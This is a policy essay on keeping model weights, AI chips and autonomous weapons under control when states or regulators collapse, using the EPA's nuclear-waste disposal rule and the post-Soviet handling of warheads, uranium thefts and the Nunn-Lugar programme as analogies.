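# Keeping control of dangerous AI when regulators or states collapse

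## What enforcement does and how it fails

Governments and companies keep dangerous technology under control mostly by paying people to look after it. Inspectors count it, guards protect it, engineers maintain the locks and alarms, and police and courts deal with anyone who steals it. The body that organises this work is the enforcing authority, which can be a state, a regulator or a company's security staff. Most proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that such a body exists, but states sometimes dissolve and companies often go bankrupt. Which protections on a dangerous AI system would still work a year after the last official, guard or security engineer was paid?

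The things at stake are model weights, AI chips and autonomous weapons. A model's weights are a file of numbers produced by training, which the research organisation RAND describes as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A thief can therefore sometimes use it for a tiny fraction of what training cost, according to earlier security research quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). "Compute" means the specialised chips, and the data centres full of them, that developers use to make and run models. Training is the process of repeatedly adjusting the weights, using huge quantities of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

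According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes a single cluster of only a few. A militia or criminal group in a collapsed state would therefore not need to train a model, only to obtain a copy of the weights and a small number of chips.

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once somebody activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

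### The work an enforcing authority does

Nobody can guard a dangerous thing without knowing where it is and who holds it. Newly made chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because a few factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Under the restraint plan that Barnett describes, states would track chips as they leave the factory, move every large cluster into data centres that they can monitor, and verify one another's compliance. The same paper explains how such an inventory becomes inaccurate. Smuggled chips often leave no formal records, so financial intelligence and supply-chain paperwork may never reveal them. A register that nobody updates also becomes less accurate with every sale or theft.

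Guarding, the task most people think of first, requires fences and armed staff for a warehouse of chips. Guarding model weights also requires engineers who install security updates, watch the traffic leaving the network and decide who may log in to the servers.

Detecting a loss is a separate task, and it is unusually hard with AI. The next inventory count will reveal a stolen warhead, but it won't reveal a copied file, because the original is still there. Ordinary training already spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and, as Barnett points out, nobody has yet worked out how to prove that every copy is gone. The theft therefore has to be detected while the copying is under way, and somebody has to respond.

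Enforcement also relies on the threat of punishment, which deters states only if each government believes that others will detect a violation and act on it. An engineer thinking of selling a model's weights similarly weighs the chance of arrest. Companies can impose a milder penalty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a set of proposals on AI and national security, recommends "know-your-customer" checks, in which an AI provider verifies its users' identities and cuts off those who try to get around a model's safeguards.

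Renewal is the least visible enforcement task. Cryptographic keys expire, batteries and cooling pumps wear out, and licences lapse. Knowledge also goes out of date. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that best practices for AI safeguards can change each year, and that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify the new ones. Attackers keep learning even when nobody updates the safeguards.

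These jobs depend on one another. Police cannot punish a theft that nobody noticed, and nobody is likely to notice the theft of something that isn't on any list. The jobs also stop at different speeds. A guard can leave his post in a minute, but a key may stay valid for months after the office that issued it has closed.

### Three ways an authority fails

When a state dissolves, its guards and records can pass to a successor, as happened with the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons after 1991. Guarding may then continue without a break, since the same soldiers can stay at the same sites. Tasks that relied on the whole of the old state are more vulnerable. One capital may hold the inventory for sites that are now in several countries. Wages may have come from a treasury that no longer exists, and spare parts from a factory that is now across a border. Potential thieves may also be unsure for a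 while whose law applies.

When a state collapses without a successor, every enforcement task stops at about the same time. This happened at many weapons depots in Iraq after 2003 and in Libya after 2011, where nobody took over the guarding. The loss of guards matters most at first, because everyone living nearby can see that they have gone. Records may survive, but without guards they mainly help looters find what was stored there.

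In the third case, an institution fails in a working state. A regulator loses its budget or an AI company goes bankrupt, while courts, police and government carry on. Theft remains a crime, and the police will still come to a break-in at a data centre. But specialist work lapses, such as spotting unusual copying, renewing keys, or knowing which of a failed company's servers hold weights, and an ordinary police force could not easily do it. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, observes that AI governance often overlooks the end of a system's life. It argues that withdrawal obligations should cover a model's after-effects as well as stopping it. That seems right, but only a solvent organisation could carry out such an obligation.

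Real cases will mix these. A government can lose a province and keep its capital, and some authorities decay over years without ever falling. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that in fragile states worn down by long wars, leaders may turn to AI systems to fill intelligence, coordination and decision-making roles they can no longer staff. They consider this plausible but dependent on context, and think the danger could shrink or even reverse if humans keep effective oversight. If leaders did come to rely on AI this way, the authority would still exist on paper but would depend on the technology it was supposed to control.

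### Active and passive safeguards

An active safeguard, such as a patrol around a weapons store, works only while people keep guarding, inspecting or renewing licences. A passive safeguard, such as the concrete over the store, keeps working for some time with nobody attending to it. An alarm looks passive, but it protects very little unless somebody responds when it rings. Whether a lock still protects anything after the people in charge disappear depends largely on whether it was designed to stay locked or to unlock without them.

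The United States has written a version of this distinction into law for radioactive waste, which stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the rule, 40 CFR Part 191, in 1985. It requires designers to provide a reasonable expectation that a disposal site will contain the waste for 10,000 years. According to the text reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Environmental Standards for Disposal* (2023), the chance of releases above set limits must be below one in 10, and the chance of releases more than ten times those limits must be below one in 1,000.

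What may the designers count on to get there? The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2006), section 191.14, tell agencies to keep up active controls for as long as is practicable. The safety assessments, however, "shall not consider any contributions from active institutional controls" once 100 years have passed since disposal. Active controls here mean controlling access, doing maintenance, cleaning up leaks and monitoring the site, which is close to the list of enforcement tasks above. So for 9,900 of the 10,000 years, the design has to work on the assumption that nobody is doing any of them. (Sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian nuclear regulator, fall outside section 191.14 and have comparable provisions of their own.)

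The EPA gave its reasons in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in September 1985. Its draft had let planners rely on active controls for "a few hundred years", but many commenters thought that too long, and the agency went back to the 100 years it had considered in 1978. The 100-year figure is a somewhat arbitrary judgement, but the principle behind it is firmer. Active controls did not look reliable enough over the time the waste stays dangerous, so isolation had to come from the choice of site and the design of the store.

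The rule's "passive institutional controls" include warning markers and archives, but also government ownership of the land and regulations on its use, and those last two need a government. The rule's requirement for physical barriers, both engineered and natural, corresponds better to a passive safeguard. Even these barriers wear out. Companion rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for waste packages that would last 300 to 1,000 years, after which the surrounding rock was expected to provide most of the containment.

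Regulators were sceptical of markers and records too. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Active institutional controls* section repeats the 100-year limit. A companion section, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls*, caps the credit for markers and records at several hundred years. Non-binding EPA guidance, reprinted by Lexaris, adds that planners can never assume such measures will keep everybody out. It puts accidental intrusion in sedimentary rock at no more than 30 exploratory boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years.

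There are two reasons not to apply the rule to AI unchanged. First, hardly anyone wants nuclear waste. The rule steers sites away from valuable minerals so that nobody has a reason to dig, and the worst intrusion planners are expected to consider under the guidance is someone drilling for something else. Model weights and weapons attract people who want them, and a barrier that stops a driller may not stop a thief with a year to work undisturbed. Second, 100 years is the longest that planners may claim guards will last. The limit doesn't predict how long they will actually last, and for a state already in trouble a sensible limit might be a few weeks.

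Designers list every protection and then cross out those that depend on people acting after a certain date. An AI safeguard can be tested the same way by asking who must act for it to work, who pays them, and what happens if nobody acts. Pay is a separate question because even a guard who has full legal authority and intends to stay needs an income to support a family.

A know-your-customer check needs employees to verify identities and review suspicious accounts, and the company pays them out of its revenue. If they leave while the servers keep running, existing users keep their access and nobody cuts off the abusive ones. If the servers stop too, the service ends and the check is no longer needed. The check never applied to stolen copies of the weights running on someone else's machine.

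*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three anonymous rounds. Its definition of responsibility covers who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, all of which could disappear in the kind of collapse considered here.

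### How much research exists

Hardly any published work deals directly with AI under institutional collapse. The closest is by Kempkey and colleagues, who argue that research on advanced AI and war has looked almost exclusively at conflict between great powers. They ask whether other wars, including civil wars, might pose at least a tenth as much catastrophic risk as great-power war. Such wars are common. The paper cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. It lists the decay of institutional capacity among the factors that recur across its causal pathways, but not among its five priorities. The part on losing control of AI systems is the most relevant to collapse, but Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative of the three parts and do not quantify it. Their whole analysis applies only if weaker states and armed groups obtain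 highly capable AI.

In other work, the enforcing authority stays in place. Barnett considers smuggling, hostile rivals and war between the United States and China, but in every case governments still exist to impose restraints. *AI Emergency Preparedness* gives the federal government the task of detecting and responding to the theft of weights from an American developer. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about a scenario in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices, and the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

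The literature on nuclear precedents has a similar gap. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of a technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The collapse of the enforcing state is not among them. The closest work is Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies requires a high degree of trust.

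Any argument about AI in a failed state therefore has to rest mostly on analogy. Hatz defends the practice, arguing that nuclear history can show what will not work even where the technologies differ, but also reports the standard objections that there is only one nuclear age to learn from and that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise. A more specific objection in the same review, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, probably matters more here. The historical cases are fairly good evidence about how unpaid guards, looters and successor governments behave, and there is little reason to expect them to behave very differently around a data centre. The cases are much weaker evidence about how a file spreads once somebody has copied it.

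## How the Soviet nuclear warheads were kept together

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and left its nuclear weapons scattered across several new countries. *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (Allison, 2012) puts the total at 35,000 weapons, held at thousands of sites across eleven time zones. Other estimates are closer to 30,000. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, worked on removing these weapons as an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton, so he is partly judging his own work.

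About 3,200 of the weapons were strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. These are the large warheads that long-range missiles and bombers carry, and most were on missiles that crews could fire at the United States. At least 22,000 more, in Russia and the other republics, were tactical weapons, which have smaller yields and shorter ranges and were meant for the battlefield. Some would have fitted into a duffel bag, which made them the obvious target for a thief.

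Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, gave the best-known estimate of the danger on television that December. He said that if the Soviets had 25,000 weapons and did an excellent job, keeping 99 percent of them under control, they would still lose 250. With Allison's total of 35,000, they would lose 350. The guards would have had to keep more than 99.997 percent of those under control to lose fewer than one.

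Cheney's calculation was an illustration, although he also said he had to expect the break-up to spread nuclear weapons. The calculation is misleading because it treats each warhead as a separate risk, when warheads are stored together in depots and one unit guards many of them. A one percent chance of losing all 25,000 gives the same average loss as a certain loss of 250, but it also means a 99 percent chance of losing none. A good outcome is therefore less surprising than Cheney's figure suggests, and also weaker evidence that the danger was small.

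The outcome was good. By 2012, Allison writes, nobody had discovered a single former Soviet nuclear weapon outside Russia.

### The withdrawal of the tactical warheads

The withdrawal of the warheads began before the Soviet Union dissolved. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev, and for three days it was unclear who controlled the arsenal. Allison, who was in Moscow, wrote privately to America's most senior military officer, Colin Powell, to warn that a break-up of the country could lead to a loss of control over the weapons.

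In September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from its forces around the world, and challenged Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads. He also promised to take tactical weapons off surface ships and multipurpose submarines, and to move air defence missile warheads into central stores. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, repeated and extended these promises in January 1992.

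None of this was legally binding, and either side could have reversed it. That was a weakness, but it also meant no parliament had to ratify anything. START I, a treaty on strategic weapons that the two countries had signed in July 1991, did not enter into force until December 1994. By then the tactical weapons had been in Russia for more than two years.

The new states also had to agree. Their leaders met in Minsk on 30 December 1991 and, as the journal Russia in Global Affairs recounts, left the weapons in Ukraine under a joint command until their elimination, with a deadline of 1 July 1992 for the tactical weapons. Only the Russian president could decide to use nuclear weapons, and he needed the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

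Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, then stopped the shipments. The Federation of American Scientists dates his order to 12 March 1992. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a debate about the historian Mariana Budjeryn's book on Ukraine's disarmament, places it in February. Budjeryn attributes the halt to Ukraine's quarrel with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Sinovets, who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, adds that he was apparently interested in a Ukrainian deterrent, and that he resented Yeltsin for making promises about weapons in Ukraine without asking him.

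Russian officials threatened in reply that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". Oleksandr Skipalskiy, a former Ukrainian intelligence official, told RFE/RL that he had ordered a review of the transfers and that it called for Ukraine to cancel them. But Ukraine's civilian leaders did not control the weapons, and the defence ministry, still under heavy Russian influence, resumed the shipments without their consent. The two presidents signed an agreement on procedures on 18 April. A digest of the region's press by JPRS (1992), an American government translation service, lists a report of 6 May that the last tactical weapons had left Ukraine, and another that an official could not confirm this.

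The old chain of command kept working after the Soviet state collapsed, partly by ignoring Ukraine's government. This helped keep the warheads together, but it also left Ukraine determined to have a say over the strategic ones.

Allison calls the operation a logistical triumph and counts 14,000 tactical warheads returned to Russia. Russian troops loaded them onto trucks, trains and aircraft while the whole state was in disorder. It is hard to say how many moved after the collapse. Ukraine, the largest holder, accounts for only about 3,000. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, by Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn, notes that Moscow had already removed the warheads from Eastern Europe and most of the other republics before August 1991. If that is right, many of the 14,000 probably moved while the Soviet Union still existed, and the new states had fewer left to return than the total suggests.

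### The bargain with Ukraine

Belarus followed Moscow's lead and Kazakhstan hesitated only briefly, but Ukraine was harder to persuade. After the tactical weapons had gone, it still had about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers. That arsenal would have made it the world's third-largest nuclear power, but Moscow kept the launch codes.

In July 1990, before Ukraine was independent, its parliament promised in a declaration of sovereignty to give up nuclear weapons. In an interview for Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn gives two reasons. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned Ukrainians against both nuclear technology and Moscow. And because missile units in Ukraine took their orders directly from Moscow, Ukrainian politicians thought the country could not become independent while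 the missiles stayed.

By 1992 many members of Ukraine's parliament wanted something in return for giving up the weapons. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the talks, recalls that Ukraine needed answers to four questions: what would protect it once the weapons were gone, who would pay for the valuable uranium inside them, who would pay to destroy the missiles and silos, and where and how they would be destroyed. Ukraine also claimed to own the weapons. Russia rejected the claim outright, and American officials tried to avoid the subject because arguing about it achieved nothing.

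Allison is frank about how the Americans bargained. He told Ukrainian officials that if he were advising the Russian general staff, and Ukraine was about to take operational control of the missiles, he would recommend attacking them. American economic help depended on disarmament. Russian negotiators said that the warheads were past their service life and might leak or explode, and the Americans did not correct the exaggeration.

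Some prominent Americans thought the policy was wrong. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine could reliably deter Russia only with nuclear weapons. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser, thought that Ukraine's independence mattered far more than how quickly it disarmed.

Ukraine built missiles, but it could not enrich uranium or make plutonium, so it could not have replaced the warheads as they aged. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which Budjeryn says made them a poor threat against a neighbour. Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Konstantin Morozov, told Allison that the country lacked the technical capacity to keep the weapons safe. Others in Kyiv believed that even weapons they could not fire gave the country some protection. Budjeryn found that few politicians wanted to keep the arsenal as a deterrent, and that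 most wanted fair compensation and recognition that the weapons were Ukraine's to give up.

After talks between Russia and Ukraine failed in September 1993, the United States joined the negotiations directly. In January 1994 Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Agreement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia would send back reactor fuel equal in value to the uranium in the warheads. The United States would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and Ukraine would receive security assurances.

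The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995 and Ukraine in June 1996, and by the end of that year all 3,200 were in Russia.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Part of the American payment came from the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its creators, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. In cooperative threat reduction, an outside state agrees with the holder of weapons to help secure or destroy them and to help employ the people who made them. Congress had no time left for hearings in 1991, so the senators attached their proposal to a spending bill.

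The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act became law on 12 December 1991. It allowed the United States to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to help transport and guard them before their destruction, and to set up safeguards against their spread. A companion law let the Defense Department use up to $400 million for this, but the money had to come from other parts of the defence budget. Officials therefore had to find people willing to give up funds from their programmes.

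The United States gave goods and services, never cash. It took time to sign an agreement with the recipient state, work out a project in detail, meet the legal conditions for moving the money, and then order the equipment. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) that most of the $400 million had not been assigned to specific projects by July of that year. GAO's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993) found that officials had committed only $20.4 million by the end of 1992. They had meanwhile made 343 trips to the former Soviet Union, which cost about $1.7 million.

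The fullest account of the early years is GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994). The first purchases for Russia included:

- armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit
- security kits for 115 railway wagons that carried warheads
- protective suits, radiation detectors and other equipment for responding to accidents
- containers for the nuclear material from dismantled warheads

American engineers spent two years on the wagons because surplus American wagons proved too difficult to adapt to Russian railways. The Russians removed the fire suppression equipment from the kits because it was too heavy. GAO judged that the aid might make transport somewhat safer but would not bring it up to Western standards.

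Much of the delay was political. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign the agreement on destroying missiles, which held up its first $135 million, and the Russian parliament delayed a science centre for almost two years. At the end of the 1993 budget year, $212 million of the original spending permission expired unused.

The two sides also distrusted each other. Allison reports that Russians suspected the programme of being a cover for spying, while Americans complained that Russians were diverting the money. Russia refused to let Americans take part in dismantling warheads, and would accept American measures for monitoring a planned storage site only if the arrangement was reciprocal. As a result, the programme mostly paid for supporting equipment, such as wagons and containers, while only Russians handled the weapons.

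The agreements gave the United States the right to examine how recipients used the aid, but in 1994, with about $50 million already spent, GAO found that the Defense Department had not begun any audits. Under the system described in a later GAO report, also called *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, teams from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency and technical experts could audit each project in Russia up to three times a year. They modelled these audits on one planned for the armoured blankets. Congress also required yearly reports on whether recipients were using the aid as intended. According to *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a subsequent review for Congress, the programme moved from supplying equipment to paying contractors for services, and Congress eventually authorised more than $3 billion in total.

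Over two decades the programme destroyed more than 2,370 strategic missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines, according to Allison. It also paid for housing in Ukraine for officers whose jobs had disappeared. In Russia, at least, some of the destruction might have happened anyway. GAO concluded in 1994 that Russia could meet its START I obligations without American help, since it had been dismantling missiles under treaties for decades and already owned cranes and cutting tools like those the programme offered. The Defense Department disputed this part of the analysis. GAO thought the aid looked crucial in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which lacked both the equipment and the money.

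### Why nobody has found a stolen warhead

Nobody can prove that every warhead is safe. Allison says the size of the Soviet tactical arsenal remains unknown, and without a reliable total, no later count could show that a warhead was missing. But in more than thirty years, no stolen warhead has exploded, appeared for sale or turned up in a police raid. That is fairly strong evidence that none is missing, particularly as police did catch people with stolen uranium in the same period.

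Allison credits the nuclear workers and guards, the Russian government, American money, and the shared interests of Washington and Moscow. These explanations are compatible, but some of these factors came too late to explain the withdrawal of tactical warheads.

| Date | Warheads | American aid |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | Congress permits up to $400 million |
| May 1992 | The last tactical warheads leave Ukraine | The first armoured blankets are still two months away |
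| July 1992 | All the tactical warheads are in Russia | 250 sets of blankets arrive |
| December 1992 | Talks continue over the strategic warheads | Officials have committed $20.4 million |
| June 1994 | Strategic warheads are leaving Ukraine | Officials have spent about $50 million, some $30,000 of it on Ukraine |
| June 1996 | The last strategic warheads leave Ukraine | In 1994 officials had expected commitments of almost $600 million by late 1995 |

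American equipment did not move the tactical warheads. GAO notes that deliveries of the blankets, which were meant for warheads in transit, began soon after Russia had finished the withdrawal. The weapons a thief could most easily have carried away were back in Russia before the programme had delivered much. Allison's summary of the programme's achievements mentions the 14,000 tactical warheads in the sentence after the strategic ones it financed, so a reader could easily think the programme moved the tactical ones too.

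Money mattered more for the strategic warheads, though at first most of it was only promised. When Ukraine signed the Trilateral Agreement, it had received hardly any aid, but the United States had committed to pay over 70 percent of the estimated cost of destroying Ukraine's missiles and bombers. After an emergency request from Ukraine, the Defense Department also sent fuel, cranes, vehicles and batteries, which Ukraine used to help return warheads to Russia.

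The warheads probably stayed together in the first months mainly because the military organisation that guarded them survived. The Twelfth Main Directorate, a specialist branch of the Soviet defence ministry, looked after nuclear weapons, and it became part of the Russian ministry with its staff and routines largely intact. The same people stayed in place even where custody changed hands. A Ukrainian general's memoir shows that the three central warhead stores in Ukraine passed to Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. Budjeryn had written that Moscow kept control of them, but she accepts in her reply to Pifer and colleagues that this was a mistake. Retired Russian officers told Pifer that they had not been worried, because they had served with the Ukrainian officers in the Soviet missile forces and trusted them.

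It isn't clear which state these soldiers served. Ukrainian officials said that military personnel in the country, apart from the Black Sea Fleet, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992. The Belfer Center dates the oaths of many missile units, including some that held warheads, to mid-1993, and Budjeryn's book says that senior missile commanders waited until February 1994. For perhaps two years, then, some of the people guarding strategic warheads may have had no settled allegiance to any state, yet they kept guarding them. This is the most encouraging fact in the episode, because it suggests that a disciplined unit can outlast the government that created it, at least for a while and at least if someone keeps feeding and paying it.

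Allison gives much of the credit to the professionalism and patriotism of nuclear workers. This is plausible but hard to test, since the main evidence for it is that no warheads are known to have gone missing. These qualities cannot have been general in the armed forces, because the Russian defence ministry reported 4,000 cases of conventional weapons missing from its depots in 1992 and nearly 6,500 in 1993. The warheads were probably safer because a separate organisation held them. It kept them in special stores under specialist guards, where a missing warhead would have been hard to hide, whereas rifles were everywhere and easy to sell.

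The governments chose to act because they had shared interests. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter find that Moscow answered Bush's offer for much the same reasons that Washington made it. Both capitals also wanted Russia to be the only nuclear successor. Of the two, only Russia could take the warheads apart, and only the United States could offer Ukraine money and mediate. If Washington had followed Mearsheimer's advice, the strategic warheads might have stayed where they were. An agreement between presidents could not stop a sergeant from selling a warhead, so security also depended on the guards, who were still at their posts in 1992.

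AI would probably lack this advantage, because an AI company's security staff do not belong to a service that a successor government would automatically inherit.

### What became of the programme and the promises

Cooperation with Russia lasted about twenty years. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the original agreement without changes, and a narrower one replaced it in June 2013. Russia took over the cost of destroying its own missiles and chemical weapons. Most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security ended in late 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

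The programme still exists in 2026, under the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but now works mainly outside Russia. Congress first allowed it to spend money beyond the former Soviet Union in 2003. The programme then paid to destroy Albania's 16 tons of chemical weapons, which took about three years. Albania had disclosed the stockpile and wanted to be rid of it. The programme has always needed a holder who is willing to cooperate.

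The assurances to Ukraine have fared much worse. On 5 December 1994, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted a binding guarantee, but the United States refused to give one. Budjeryn told Arms Control Today that the text mostly repeated existing promises, such as those in the UN Charter. The only new element was a clause requiring the signatories to consult one another if a problem arose.

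Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The United States, Britain and Ukraine called the consultation, which took place in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister was in the city but did not attend. Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on Crimea, and fighting spread to eastern Ukraine. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has since called the decision to disarm "absolutely stupid, illogical, and very irresponsible", RFE/RL reports. Robin Möser, who contributed to the forum with Pifer and colleagues, calls the memorandum "a profoundly useless document". Budjeryn still thinks disarming was right. If Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, it would have lost Western aid and loans, and the Belfer Center thinks Russia might have attacked it in the 1990s. Pifer agrees that trying to keep them would have seriously harmed Ukraine,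 but he concedes Kyiv might have chosen differently if it had seriously expected an invasion.

All of them accept that such promises are now worth less. Budjeryn asks what anyone could offer North Korea to persuade it to disarm, and Pifer expects that future holders will demand firmer commitments. A government that inherits something dangerous from a dissolved state will probably ask for more than Ukraine did, and the negotiations may take longer. Ukraine's took more than two years, and during that time the strategic warheads were safe mainly because the guards stayed.

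## Nuclear material and weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse

Nobody has found a stolen Soviet warhead, but in the 1990s police in Russia, Germany and the Czech Republic caught people trying to sell stolen uranium or plutonium. The Soviet Union had made about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and 200 tonnes of plutonium. A bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium. Much of this material was not in weapons, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) places it at 80 to 100 laboratories, fuel factories and naval sites, mostly in Russia. One American official thought there might be 35 more sites.

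### Why material was harder to guard than warheads

A thief has to take a warhead whole, but an employee can steal uranium a little at a time because it comes as powder, pellets, rods and disks. Uranium that has not been in a reactor is also so weakly radioactive that a person can carry it in a pocket.

The owners of nuclear material often didn't know how much they had. A research institute at Obninsk, near Moscow, kept 70,000 to 80,000 small disks of uranium and plutonium for a single reactor. When GAO's auditors visited, the institute had no exact count. Fewer than 100 of the disks would be enough for a crude bomb, according to Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), an American television investigation.

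Soviet accounting for nuclear material was designed to track production quotas, not to detect theft. Clerks kept the records on paper, and plants assumed a standard rate of loss for material stuck in pipes instead of measuring the actual loss. American laboratory officials told GAO that some managers may have kept material off the books to cover production shortfalls. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), the US Energy Department later judged that 603 tonnes of nuclear material in Russia were at risk of theft. An error of just 0.1 percent in the records for that material could have left about 600 kilograms unaccounted for, enough for about two dozen uranium bombs.

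The Soviet Union made up for poor records of its nuclear material by controlling people. Nuclear workers lived in closed cities under KGB surveillance, and at least three people, one of them from the security services, had to be present when anyone handled it. Nobody could easily travel abroad to find a buyer. These were all active safeguards, and they weakened along with the state that ran them.

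*Loose nukes fears* (Bunn, 1998) collected reports from that year's financial crisis, when pay stopped arriving. Some guards left their posts to look for food, and others wouldn't patrol because they had no winter uniforms. An American team in Moscow saw a building with 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that had no guard because the institute could not afford $200 a month for one.

The soldiers who guarded warheads also went hungry. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002) reports that the Russian military closed a warhead storage site in 1997 because its workers were on hunger strike. Yet no warhead is known to have disappeared, so unpaid wages cannot fully explain the thefts of nuclear material. It probably mattered more that a worker could steal uranium in amounts too small for anyone to notice.

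### The known thefts

Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium from Luch, a research plant in Podolsk that developed reactors for spacecraft, where he had worked for more than 25 years. He had read a newspaper article about the price of uranium and wanted money for a refrigerator and a stove. According to Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia*, he took about 50 grams at a time over five months from May 1992, while his colleagues were out smoking, and kept the uranium on his balcony. He knew the accounting system well enough to take less than it would register, so the plant's books still balanced. Police caught him by accident when they arrested some friends he was with at the railway station, and a court gave him three years' probation.

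The largest theft was at the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk in November 1993. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*, a naval officer walked out with submarine fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of uranium after his brother, who worked at the yard, told him it was poorly guarded. The thieves hid the fuel in a garage for months while they looked for a buyer. The court sentenced two men to three and a half years each and acquitted a third.

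*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists ten trafficking cases from 1992 to 1995 that other sources or official reports support. In most, the thief was an employee who was short of money, acted alone and had little idea how to find a buyer.

| When and where found | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992, Podolsk | 1.5 kg of uranium, 90% enriched | Police arrested the thief during an unrelated investigation |
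| May 1993, Vilnius | About 150 g of uranium, 50% enriched | Investigators found it in a shipment of beryllium metal in a bank vault |
| July 1993, Andreeva Guba naval base | 1.8 kg of uranium, 36% enriched | Security officers noticed that fuel rods were missing |
| March 1994, St Petersburg | About 3 kg of uranium, 90% enriched | Security agents arrested three men trying to sell it |
| May 1994, Tengen, Germany | 6 g of plutonium | Police came to a suspect's home about something else |
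| June 1994, Landshut, Germany | 0.8 g of uranium, 88% enriched | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| June 1994, Murmansk (Sevmorput) | 4.5 kg of uranium, 20% enriched | A suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities |
| August 1994, Munich | 363 g of plutonium | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| December 1994, Prague | 2.7 kg of uranium, 88% enriched | An anonymous tip led police to a parked car |
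| June 1995, Moscow | 1.7 kg of uranium, 21% enriched | Security agents caught the sellers in a sting |

Andreeva Guba seems to be the only case in which anyone noticed the loss before the arrests. The thieves cut an alarm wire, forced a padlock and carried off two rods, each eight feet long. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* reports that the alarm was no use because the guard watching it was one of the thieves. In the other cases, the authorities relied on luck, informers or stings.

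### The trouble with counting seizures

The ten cases add up to about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than one bomb's worth. This total leaves out any thieves who succeeded, and nobody knows whether police caught most of the thieves. Many were caught because they offered the uranium to a policeman or talked to the wrong colleague, risks that a thief who already had a buyer did not run.

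Stings can also inflate the count. The same undercover buyer worked on the Landshut and Munich cases, and his offers may have brought out material that nobody would otherwise have tried to sell. Frontline linked the Landshut, Munich and Prague seizures to one trader in Obninsk, so three rows of the table may come from a single leak.

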